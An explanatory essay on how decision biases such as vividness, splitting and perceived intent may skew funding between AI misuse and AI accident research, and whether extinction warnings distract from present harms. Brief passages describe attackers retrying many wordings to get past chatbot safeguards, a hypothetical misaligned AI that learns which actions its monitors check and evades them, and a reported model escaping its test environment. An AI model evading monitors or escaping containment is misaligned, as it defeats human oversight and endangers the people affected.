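In an experiment published in 1993, the decision researcher Eric Johnson and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance on a flight. On average, people would pay about $14 for cover against terrorism and about $12 for cover against death from any cause, even though the second policy includes everything in the first. Hogarth (2002), in *Insurance and safety after September 11, 2001*, uses the result to show that a very specific description can make an event seem much riskier.

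The $2 difference is small. More surprisingly, people would pay about $14 for cover against terrorism alone and about $10 for mechanical failure alone, a total of $24, which is twice the price for all causes together. Naming a cause seems to have made people willing to pay more to insure against it, even when the cause was mundane. The higher price for terrorism cover also does not show that people thought terrorism more likely than mechanical failure, since they may have just dreaded dying in a terrorist attack more.

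The same researchers also found an effect with undramatic wording. Fox reports in *The Impact of Extreme Events in Decisions Under Uncertainty* that people said they would pay more for insurance that covered hospital treatment for "any disease or accident" than for insurance that covered it "for any reason". Fox suggests that the longer description helps people remember times when someone needed a hospital.

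Fox's own research suggests that splitting an event into parts has another effect. When people are unsure, they lean towards giving every possibility on a list the same probability, even if the descriptions aren't vivid. A funder with no idea which AI danger was greatest, shown a list of four kinds of misuse and one entry for accidents, would lean towards giving misuse 80% of the total. With one entry for misuse and four for accidents, the funder would lean towards 20%.

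Splitting can affect experts as well. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from political specialists. In exercises described in his *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists considered detailed accounts of how different futures might come about, including the break-up of Canada. The probabilities they then gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to more than one, so they could not all be right. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were more susceptible than those who saw the world through one big idea, because they could see how each story might come true and gave too much probability to too many of them.

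An organisation that writes scenarios for every danger might therefore overrate them all. If it overrates them all by the same proportion, the best way to divide its budget doesn't change. But writing many detailed scenarios for some dangers and none for others would distort how it divides the budget.

### Does vividness matter in itself?

None of these experiments isolates vividness. The experiment with recorded names varied how easy the names were to remember, and the Polish study added a single plain clause. Ease of recall is also different from detail, since a long technical report can be detailed without being memorable.

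Emotion can make a small chance matter more to people without making it seem more likely. Fox describes an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which people found an electric shock about as unattractive as losing $20. Yet they would pay seven times as much to avoid a 1% chance of the shock as to avoid a 1% chance of losing the money. The experimenters had told them the probability, so the prospect of pain did not change how likely they thought the shock was.

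*Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson, 1982) reviewed experiments that compared colourful wording with dull wording, illustrated text with plain text, and film with print. Most found that the vivid version influenced people's judgments no more than the other version. Stories about individual cases often influenced people more than statistics did, but that may only show that people make poor use of statistics.

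Taylor and Thompson also suggested why laboratory experiments might miss a real effect. In a typical experiment, everyone reads one message because the experimenter asks them to. Outside the laboratory, people have many messages to choose from, and a vivid one may have more influence simply because people read it. A foundation employee with 200 proposals on the desk has the same kind of choice, so the failure to find an effect in experiments may not apply there. But most of the studies Taylor and Thompson reviewed had not tested this explanation.

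In *The Vividness Effect: Elusive or Illusory?* (1988), Rebecca Collins, Taylor and colleagues later reported that colourful language persuaded people no more than dull language did, although the same people thought it would be more persuasive to others. Critics who assume that gripping stories sway funders may also be overestimating the power of vivid messages.

More recent evidence gives the critics more support. In 2016, Jérôme Blondé and Fabien Girandola combined the results of many persuasion experiments and concluded that vivid messages can be more persuasive, though not in all circumstances. The effect seems to depend partly on whether the vivid material expresses the message's main point. In experiments that Rosanna Guadagno and colleagues published in 2011, messages became more persuasive when it did, but not when the vivid material decorated something else. A story about a bioweapon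 attack meets this condition because the attack is its main point. But most of this research measured attitudes towards an issue, and changing people's attitudes is not the same as raising their estimate of a probability.

Experiments support the effects of detail, of splitting a danger into parts and of ease of recall better than they support any general effect of vividness. The critics' argument doesn't depend on a general effect, because the scenarios they complain about are usually detailed and memorable as well as striking. But if a funder removed the lurid language from a scenario and kept its characters and plot, most of the bias would probably remain.

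### When a scenario seems too strange

People can also greatly underestimate the chance of a disaster. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1973 that people treat an event as impossible or very unlikely if no reasonable story comes to mind. They cited a study in which people who managed land on flood plains seemed unable to imagine a flood worse than the ones they had lived through. *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012) recounts that before the 1984 chemical accident at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, firms in the industry thought the chance of such an accident too low to consider. In a laboratory experiment on insurance against unlikely losses, many people offered nothing for cover.

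A person who ignores every danger below a certain probability may react suddenly when a story makes one seem more likely than that. According to Fox, the largest earthquake to strike the continental United States hit the area around New Madrid, Missouri, in 1812. By the late 1980s, people there probably gave earthquakes little thought. Then the climatologist Iben Browning predicted one for around 3 December 1990. Earthquake experts rejected the forecast, but residents rushed to buy insurance and many planned to leave. Although the prediction had no sound basis, some of the people who bought insurance because of it may have needed coverage all along.

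Science fiction makes a danger both familiar and easy to dismiss. Most people can easily picture a machine that turns on its makers, so the availability heuristic should make them think it likely. But because they know the idea from films, a warning about such a machine may sound like a film plot if they judge by resemblance, as people did with Linda. Steven Byrnes has the impression that newcomers find deliberate destruction believable and a disobedient AI fanciful. That fits this explanation, but none of the experiments above tested it. If the explanation is right, the bias would favour research on misuse over research on misalignment.

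Novelists choose plots for their drama, so a danger's appearance in fiction is little evidence of its probability. A 1994 Tom Clancy novel ended with a pilot flying an airliner into the US Capitol. Fox writes that before September 2001 a suicide hijacking was plausible in theory but "almost unthinkable". Davies and Roy-Stang argue that people may underestimate the risk of extinction from AI because nobody can remember an extinction. The same story could raise one funder's estimate and lower another's, and a researcher who looked only at the average might conclude that it had no effect.

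### From students to professional funders

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public, who answered quickly and had little reason to care about the result. Rewards for correct answers didn't reduce errors much. In a version of the conjunction problem with dice, 65% of students chose the worse bet when they could win $25, and 62% did so when the money was imaginary.

Experts made the error too. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath but very rarely causes partial paralysis. Doctors tended to rank the two symptoms together as more likely than paralysis alone. Across five such problems, an average of 91% made this mistake. When 24 other doctors discussed their own answers to the same questions, none defended them, and most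 seemed dismayed.

Statistical training helped when the comparison was obvious. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% rated the feminist bank teller as more likely than the bank teller, compared with 82% of untrained students who used the same rating scale. Asking for counts instead of percentages also helped. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% of students gave a higher figure for the second group. When the questions asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, about 25% did. A foundation that compares its estimates side by side and has colleagues check them should catch many such errors.

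Calculating expected value correctly could still leave errors in the estimates. Fox and two colleagues studied professional options traders, who correctly multiplied probabilities by payoffs when they priced simple gambles. When the payoff depended on the future price of a familiar stock, they set higher prices for more specific events. They did the right calculation with inflated probabilities, like the funder in the worked example.

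Wording can affect professionals' judgments even when the probability is the same. Hogarth describes a study of forensic psychologists who had to decide whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. When they read that 20 out of 100 similar patients had reoffended, 41% refused. When they read that the chance was 20%, only 21% refused. The first wording may have made them picture 20 people committing crimes. Using counts of people instead of percentages helped the students with the heart-attack question, so wording that prevents one error may cause a different one.

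Insurers resemble funders more closely, because they deal with risk for a living and lose money when they misjudge it. *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2012) describes how American insurers covered terrorism at almost no extra charge before September 2001, even though the 1993 World Trade Center bombing had killed six people and caused $725 million in insured damage. After the 2001 attacks, which cost them about $40 billion, insurers excluded terrorism from many commercial policies or charged very high prices for it.

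The insurers clearly neglected the danger before 2001, but their later caution is harder to interpret. They had learned that one attack could bankrupt a company, and they had no reliable data on the chance of another. In Kunreuther and Pauly's models, a fully rational insurer also raises prices after such an attack, though probably by less than an insurer who had ignored the danger. The vividness of the attacks therefore can't explain the whole jump in prices.

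No experiment described here tested people who fund AI safety research. These funders have months to decide and can ask specialists for advice, but the specialists may have a bias of their own. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that being preoccupied with an outcome makes it come to mind more easily and therefore seem more likely. Someone who has spent ten years thinking about engineered viruses knows far more than a student about how an attack could fail, but can also think of many more ways it could succeed.

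## Why does a malicious attacker attract more concern than a malfunction?

Malice may affect people's judgment separately from vividness. People who learn that someone meant to do harm may overestimate the harm. They may also have good reason to treat the danger differently, because an attacker, unlike a software fault, can respond to defences.

### Intent and the size of the damage

In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), the Princeton psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske tested whether intent changes how much damage people see. They told 80 people about a chief executive whose bad investment cost his employees part of their pay. Some read that the investment was a mistake, and others that he made it deliberately so that the employees would work harder. The employees lost the same amount in both versions, but people who read the deliberate version rated the harm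 39% higher, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

That difference may be reasonable, since employees cheated by their boss lose trust as well as money. The result of another experiment is harder to explain this way. In it, 55 people read about a town with a water shortage and watched a list of costs, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for lost crops, flash up on a screen. They then estimated the total, which was $2,862. People who thought nobody had caused the shortage on purpose gave an average estimate of $2,753, while those who thought a man had deliberately diverted the water gave an average of $5,120.

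Offering people money for accuracy did not remove the error. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that people still overstated the costs they had just seen when they were given a separate space for punitive damages, where they could punish the man if they wanted to.

Ames and Fiske think the cause is a desire to blame, which leads people to build a case against the wrongdoer. In *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms* (2015), they measured this desire more directly. People who had read about deliberate harm were more likely to choose blaming and punishing over other appealing tasks. Another experiment measured how hard people worked at blaming and for how long.

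Legal training doesn't seem to remove the effect. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compared judges, attorneys and people without legal training. All three groups rated deliberate harms as more severe than an equivalent range of accidental harms. The judges and attorneys rated accidental harms lower than the untrained group, but rated deliberate harms about the same. However, the study asked how harmful a person's action had been, so some participants may have partly rated how wrong it was.

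In the water experiment, the average estimate for deliberate damage was 86% higher than for the same damage without intent. A funder who overrated misuse by that much in the earlier worked budget would leave only about 5% more harm than necessary. But if the funder also overestimated the probability of misuse 3.4-fold, the size of the gap between the forecasters in the Polish experiment, and the two errors multiplied, the funder would overrate misuse about sixfold and leave 43% more harm than necessary. Nobody has tested whether the effects combine in this way.

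A funder using a spreadsheet wouldn't add up a list of costs incorrectly, as the participants did. But the damage from a possible AI attack rarely comes as a list of known costs, and the attacker's intent could influence many of the guesses in an estimate.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic studied why some hazards worry people more than their death tolls would suggest. In *Perception of risk* (1987), he described research in which people rated 81 hazards on 18 characteristics, such as how new a hazard was and whether those exposed to it could control it. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so he could summarise most of the pattern with two dimensions:

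- Dread risk is high for hazards that people find frightening, uncontrollable, deadly and potentially catastrophic, and whose risks and benefits fall on different people. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power scored highest.
- Unknown risk is high for hazards that seem new, hard to observe and poorly understood by science, and whose harm appears only after a delay. Many chemical technologies scored high.

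The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted it strictly regulated. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings mostly followed how many deaths each hazard caused per year.

Neither dimension depends on malice, as the example of nuclear reactors shows. An AI system that escapes human control would probably score high on both, as would an engineered virus. A fraudulent email would probably score low on dread even though a criminal sent it. Dread therefore helps explain why people might worry more about vivid dangers than mundane ones, but not why they would worry more about misuse than accidents.

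Slovic argued that the public was partly right, because people care about things that yearly deaths leave out, such as whether those who bear a risk also receive the benefits. He also pointed out that an accident can be a warning. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it suggested that engineers understood reactors less well than they had claimed. A funder can reasonably raise an estimate of expected harm after such a warning. But expected harm already includes the deaths from a possible catastrophe, so adding weight because the catastrophe is frightening would count them twice.

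### Probability neglect

People show probability neglect when they react to how bad an outcome would be and give little weight to how likely it is. In an experiment from Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), the typical person offered $7 to escape a 1% risk of an electric shock, but only $1 to escape the same risk of losing $20. When the chance rose to 99%, the typical payment to avoid the shock rose only from $7 to $10, while the payment to avoid losing the money rose 18-fold (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, 2010). At 99%, people would pay less to avoid the shock than to avoid the loss, so the shock drew extra concern only when the chance was small.

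If avoiding a near-certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of it should be worth about 10 cents, but people offered about $7, or 70 times as much. In the worked budget, a funder who overrated misuse by a factor of 70 would spend everything on misuse and leave almost two and a half times as much harm as the best split would.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser also asked Harvard law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some students read a plain description and others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. These were the average answers:

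| Risk of cancer | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $211 |

Given the plain description, the students would pay only about four times as much to eliminate a risk ten times as large, and given the gruesome one, they would pay almost the same for both. The groups were small (one had 13 students).

Another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's findings did not replicate in a much larger study. They asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star. The kiss was chosen by 35% when the prize was certain and by 70% when there was only a 1% chance of receiving it. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated this with 7,218 people and found 51% and 47%, a small difference in the opposite direction. It did not repeat the shock experiment. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser,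 2011) reported that people wanted the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a shock as to accept a certain one. The evidence is stronger for frightening outcomes than for emotional outcomes in general.

In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2003) argued that people often worry far more about terrorism than about larger everyday risks, and that terrorists know how to exploit this. When snipers were shooting people around Washington in October 2002, some residents drove long distances to buy petrol in Virginia. Sunstein and Zeckhauser think such precautions almost certainly increased the overall risk of death. Reactions like these are part of the harm an attack does, so a measure that only reassures people can still do some good.

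Anger can have the same effect as fear, even without an attacker. Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe a study that compared radiation from nuclear waste with that from radon, a gas that seeps naturally into basements. People felt much more threatened by the waste, even when the risk and the consequences were identical. The source of the radiation affected how threatened they felt about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did. They could blame someone for the waste, even though nobody had meant to harm them. A company that releases a faulty AI product could provoke similar anger, which would draw attention to the accident.

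### How attackers differ from faults

It can be reasonable to treat attackers differently despite these biases. GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis*, an article about a special issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*, notes that people can inform, deceive, deter or distract terrorists, but not hurricanes or unreliable systems. Attackers can also look for weaknesses and reuse whatever works.

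Suppose a chatbot's safeguards fail at random on 1 harmful request in 1,000. Someone who makes one such request will almost certainly be refused. An attacker who tries 3,000 different wordings has a 95% chance of finding one that works (1 − 0.999^3000), and can then reuse or share it. The average failure rate is therefore a poor measure of the danger from a persistent attacker. Faulty products also repeat their mistakes, as the sepsis model did in many hospitals, but an attacker can search for the mistake that would do the most damage.

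Defenders can deter an attacker, an advantage they lack against a malfunction. Trager and Zagorcheva (2006) argue in *Deterring Terrorism* that threats can often work even against terrorists, whom many people assume are too fanatical to deter. A terrorist network needs financiers and other supporters who have something to lose, and its leaders have political aims that a government can threaten to set back. A defence that persuades a group not to attack at all prevents harm by every method the group might have used.

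### Three ways to lose money

A hypothetical bank uses AI software for payments, loans and payroll. A serious incident would cost it $100 million if it hit payments, $80 million if it hit loans or $60 million if it hit payroll. The bank expects one incident a year and can make any of the systems completely safe.

If the incident is an attack, securing payments saves $20 million, because an attacker who chooses the most damaging system still open moves to loans. If it is a fault, equally likely to occur in any of the three systems, securing payments saves an average of $33 million, because it removes a one-in-three chance of losing $100 million.

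| Systems secured | Loss from an attacker | Saved by the latest step | Average loss from a fault | Saved by the latest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100m | | $80m | |
| Payments | $80m | $20m | $47m | $33m |
| Payments and loans | $60m | $20m | $20m | $27m |
| All three | $0 | $60m | $0 | $20m |

Each step saves less than the one before it against faults, as in the formula for diminishing returns, but the last step saves the most against the attacker, who has a way in until then. The order of the steps also matters. If the bank secured loans first, it would avoid an average of $27 million in losses from faults but none from the attacker, who would have chosen payments anyway. Similarly, research that blocks one vivid plot could be useless against attackers who have a better option.

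The bank's records would also mislead it. Before it secured payments, it would have seen no attacks on its loans and might have concluded that the loan software was safe. Once it did secure payments, every attack would be on loans, even though faults in the loan software would be no more or less frequent than before.

Real attackers don't always find the most damaging target. Some have few skills, and some seem to choose almost at random. But even a careless attacker can move on after finding a system closed. If the attacker picked at random from the systems still open, securing payments would reduce the average loss by only $10 million, from $80 million to $70 million.

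Deterrence could make the savings much larger. Suppose the attacker will give up if no open system offers at least $70 million of damage. Securing payments still saves $20 million, but securing loans as well now saves another $80 million, because the attacker gives up rather than attacking payroll.

### Defending every route at once

The political scientist Robert Powell worked out how a defender should divide a limited budget against a strategic attacker. He wrote in *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006) that terrorists adjust to long-term defences and strike where protection is weak and the expected gains are high. In the basic version of the model in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007), the defender decides how much to spend at each site, and the attacker then picks the site with the highest expected gain. The defender should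 therefore make the attacker's best option as poor as possible by spending on the most attractive site until it is no more attractive than the next one, then spending on both until they match a third, and so on.

Suppose the bank has 30 engineers. Each engineer reduces the possible loss by $1 million if assigned to payments or loans, and by $2 million if assigned to payroll, where the software is simpler. Following Powell's rule, the bank puts 25 engineers on payments and five on loans, which leaves a possible loss of $75 million in each. This saves $25 million against the attacker but an average of only $10 million against faults. The best protection against faults is to put all 30 engineers on payroll, which would eliminate the possible loss there and save an average of $20 million, but would save nothing against the attacker.

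Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) reached the same conclusion in *Nature plays with dice* for simple cases in which each additional unit of spending at a site has the same effect as the last. A defender should concentrate spending where it has the most impact if the threat is chance, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is an attacker.

Powell also considered defences that protect every site, such as border security and intelligence. Suppose the bank introduces a check that stops half the incidents in every system. Against an attacker with one attempt, the check would save $50 million, compared with $20 million for securing payments. Against faults, it would save $40 million, compared with $33 million for securing payments. An attacker's ability to adapt can therefore be a reason to spend less on protecting one route and more on a defence that covers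 them all.

A broad defence is less valuable if attackers can keep trying. An attacker with three attempts has an 87.5% chance of getting past a check that stops half of all attempts, so the check saves only $12.5 million. If the bank also has an even chance of catching the attacker after each failed attempt, the chance of a successful attack falls to about 66%, and the saving rises to $34 million. An AI company might get a similar effect by closing the accounts of people who repeatedly ask for dangerous help, if they can't easily open new ones.

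In 2008 the security expert Bruce Schneier recommended a paper that applied similar reasoning to terrorism. It argued that protecting targets makes sense only when defenders can protect an entire class of them and losing one would have serious consequences. By that standard, many potential targets are not worth protecting.

Some defences work against both attackers and accidents. Powell gives the example of public health, where a system that detects outbreaks early would help whether a new disease came from terrorists or from nature. Budgeting for it only as protection from bioterrorism would understate its value. In *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, Zhuang and Bier (2007) also let attackers decide how hard to try. They found that stronger defences could lead attackers to reduce their effort or increase it to compensate, so a defence can be more or less beneficial than it first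 appears.

Powell's model also covers defenders who don't know which targets the attackers prefer. Attackers may not choose the most destructive attack. A group might avoid smallpox because it can't obtain the virus, or because an epidemic could reach its own supporters. A funder who put everything into stopping the plot it considered worst would be assuming that the attackers would choose that plot.

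### How much extra concern is reasonable?

An attacker who picks the system with the largest possible loss costs the bank $100 million a year, while a fault costs it $80 million on average, so the bank should consider attacks 25% more harmful than faults. People in the water experiment overstated deliberate damage by much more than that, and they had no such reason to rate it higher. The justified difference would be larger if the possible losses varied more between systems. If they were $100 million, $10 million and $10 million, an attacker would do two and a half times as much damage as the average fault.

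A higher estimate of the harm from attacks does not justify spending more on every defence against them. Securing payments was worth less against the attacker than against faults, even though the attacker was the greater danger. A funder who reacts to a bioweapon story by paying to block the exact method it describes could be overestimating both the danger and the value of the work.

Some people believe that preventing a murder matters more than preventing an accidental death. This is a moral view rather than a factual mistake, but it differs from expected harm, in which the two deaths count equally. A funder who holds this view can estimate the damage first and then openly add the extra weight, so that it doesn't inflate the estimate.

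The good reasons for extra concern depend on whether a threat adapts, not on whether it is malicious. Someone who asks a chatbot for a poison recipe and gives up when it refuses is malicious but doesn't adapt. A misaligned AI system that detected which actions its monitors checked, and achieved its aims by other means, would adapt even though no person wanted the harm. Closing one gap in its supervision might not help, because the system could exploit another, so a funder who reserved adaptive defences for human attackers would neglect a danger that needs them just as much.

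## Do dramatic AI warnings crowd out concern about ordinary harms?

Vividness and malice may raise concern about one danger without taking attention or money away from others. One set of experiments tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe lower concern about AI's present harms.

### The distraction argument

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this view and disputes it. The UK House of Lords later called fears of extinction exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the Lords listed cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation as the near-term security risks. All four are forms of misuse, so the ordinary work to be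 protected from distraction, in the Lords' version of the argument, is work against malicious users.

Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into steps. Besides the claim about investment, these include the claims that talk of extinction lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, that companies can then steer public debate towards the future, and that politicians write proposals about AI systems that don't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues answer the point about executives by noting that the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk included academics, politicians and civil society figures, many of whom had no commercial interest in the subject.

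The argument is stronger when it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The Noema essay on the "illusion" of existential risk points out that institutions have finite attention and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. If journalists cover what ministers discuss, and funders read what journalists write, a dramatic story that gets slightly more attention early on could come to dominate what all three groups focus on. They would then spend less time on biased software or bad medical advice without ever deciding that these problems matter less.

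### Testing it on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They had ChatGPT rewrite headlines and opening lines from real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing similar. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about present harms, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read none.

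In the first experiment, participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question mixed up two things, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three questions.

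The headlines about catastrophe made catastrophe seem more plausible, raising its capability rating by 0.28 points out of 5 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
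| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the 0.18-point rise was clearly significant. The 0.42-point drop in impact had an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

That drop is the study's best evidence for the distraction argument. Biased software may look less important beside the end of humanity. But the larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop. Its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4, so a small distraction effect is still possible but a large one is unlikely. The experiment that found the drop in impact also found a rise in likelihood, and expected harm depends on both.

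The ratings are also an odd measure of concern. Participants rated the impact of existential catastrophes about as high as that of present harms, which suggests they weren't using the scale to compare numbers of deaths. The present harms also included both misuse, such as deepfake pornography, and accidents, such as biased decisions, so the experiments can't show whether stories about malicious users lower concern about malfunctions.

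In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems, which is a more careful conclusion than the one in her paper's title.

### The reply that worries reinforce each other

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought anyone should have expected the result. He argued that hearing about a new danger from AI is unlikely to make people less afraid of its other dangers, and may well make them more afraid. He also thinks measures against one kind of AI harm usually help against the others, or at least don't hinder efforts to address them.

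He called the evidence "rather definitive", which is too strong, because most of the changes the study found in concern about present harms could have been due to chance. But the study was also praised by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who has often criticised extinction warnings and had no stake in defending them. He said that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought that the warnings had distracted neither the public nor the groups that lobby for AI policy. In his view, campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work since 2023, even though they were unwilling to cooperate.

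Mowshowitz allows that concerns do not always reinforce each other. People with a limited budget for reducing harm have to choose, and a critic who hears a list of five worries may attack the weakest and ignore the rest. His impression of Washington politics is that some crowding out has even happened in the opposite direction. He thinks campaigns about ordinary harms made "safety" such an unpopular word with US officials that warnings about extinction became harder to get across.

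### Which AI stories move people?

Tabi Ward, Michael Noetel and colleagues tested whether the way a story is told affects people's concern about AI. They wrote short stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons designed with AI. Each story came in two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. They had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one story each, and measured their concern about AI before and after.

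All the stories increased concern, and those with a single victim increased it by 0.06 points more on the rating scale than the others did. About two-thirds of that difference was linked to how vivid readers found the story. This supports the critics' psychological claim better than most older experiments on vividness do, although the effect is tiny and the researchers varied the kind of victim rather than vividness itself.

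The experiment does not cleanly compare misuse with accidents, so it is not clear evidence that malice adds to concern. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent that AI had helped to design, but it was also the only story set in the future, while the others came from news reports. Nor was it the only story to involve malice, since deepfakes are usually malicious too.

More fear may not produce more support for action. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* reports a study that Johanna ran for an Oxford master's dissertation. The 1,200 American participants read either no article or one of three articles on AI catastrophe, all of which covered both misuse and misalignment. The frightening article raised the share of readers who rated existential risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator, but the hopeful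 one, which described efforts to reduce the risk, increased it at least as much as the frightening one. Readers of the hopeful article were more convinced that regulation would work. The study used only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles could explain the results.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), campaigners surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Respondents saw four random messages at a time and chose which would make them most and least likely to take an action such as signing a petition.

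Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and those about existential risk came last. The order fits Steven Byrnes's impression that newcomers find deliberate destruction more believable, though the messages also differed in other ways. Colourful wording did not always make a message persuasive. One of the least persuasive was a very short story about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

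Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. Their two co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four were moved by warnings of extinction, so they had some reason to hope for a different result. But the result also supports their recommended strategy of campaigning on everyday harms first.

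The method rates the messages relative to each other, so one theme can score higher only if others score lower. It shows which message does best, but not whether hearing about one danger changes how people feel about another.

Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction warnings of 2023. They rose only in August 2025, when the news covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI extinction" rose at the same time. The researchers caution that search figures are volatile, but the episode suggests that ordinary products can produce gripping stories. A chatbot failing a suicidal teenager is an accident involving a product already on sale, and this one seems to have drawn more interest in regulation than any story about superintelligence.

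Some campaign messages now combine ordinary and catastrophic harms. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes a message that starts with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moves on to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and then warns of catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws prompted by chatbot suicides, such as compulsory testing before release, would also guard against larger disasters. They admit that politicians might pass only age limits for chatbots.

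### What happened after the warnings of 2023?

The spring of 2023 resembled a natural experiment. Within about ten weeks, an open letter called for a pause in AI development, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology, and hundreds of experts signed the statement on extinction. Late that year, someone who works in AI governance and leans towards the side worried about extinction examined whether attention to present harms had fallen since.

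Government responses were mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as extreme risks. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. But at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said existing international and national bodies were better placed to deal with the other harms.

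The analysis of search data used a statistical model to estimate how interest in existential risk affected searches for 14 topics, people and organisations connected with present harms, after allowing for interest in AI generally. For ten of them, the effect could have been zero. Searches rose for two critics, the linguist Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, and fell for two subjects, "copyright" and "AI ethics". Journalists who cover a warning of extinction often interview someone who disagrees, which could make the critic better known without telling readers much about the harms the critic works on. This explanation is a guess, since it rests on only four clear results.

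Several well-known critics also gained Twitter followers faster than before. Grants continued too. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year as its previous grant. However, Ford was already a major funder of work on present harms, so its decisions are weak evidence of what funders do when they have to choose between that work and research on more dramatic threats.

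The last piece of evidence was an analogy with environmental campaigning, where people rarely complain that climate change distracts from habitat loss. The analyst found this unconvincing because campaigners who care only about local environmental problems do make that complaint.

All of this evidence compares what happened before and after the warnings. ChatGPT was drawing people to every AI topic in those months, so attention to present harms could have grown and still been lower than it would have been without the talk of extinction. The statistical model accounts for general interest in AI but assumes that no other hidden cause affected both kinds of search. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so a few months of data could not have shown a slow change in their priorities.

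### Legislators and specialists

Three studies involve people closer to those who set priorities. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports an experiment in which researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails contained a story, some contained expert information, and the rest only described the organisation. The researchers measured engagement by whether anyone in the office clicked a link or signed up for a webinar. According to a summary on The Living Library, stories increased engagement by 30% over the basic description, and expert information worked just as well.

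One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Others were about competition between the United States and China. LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that arguments about ethical harm engaged legislators of both parties as much as arguments about economic competition. A mundane failure can therefore hold a politician's interest when told as a story. But a click takes almost no effort, and the emails did not require anyone to give up one priority for another.

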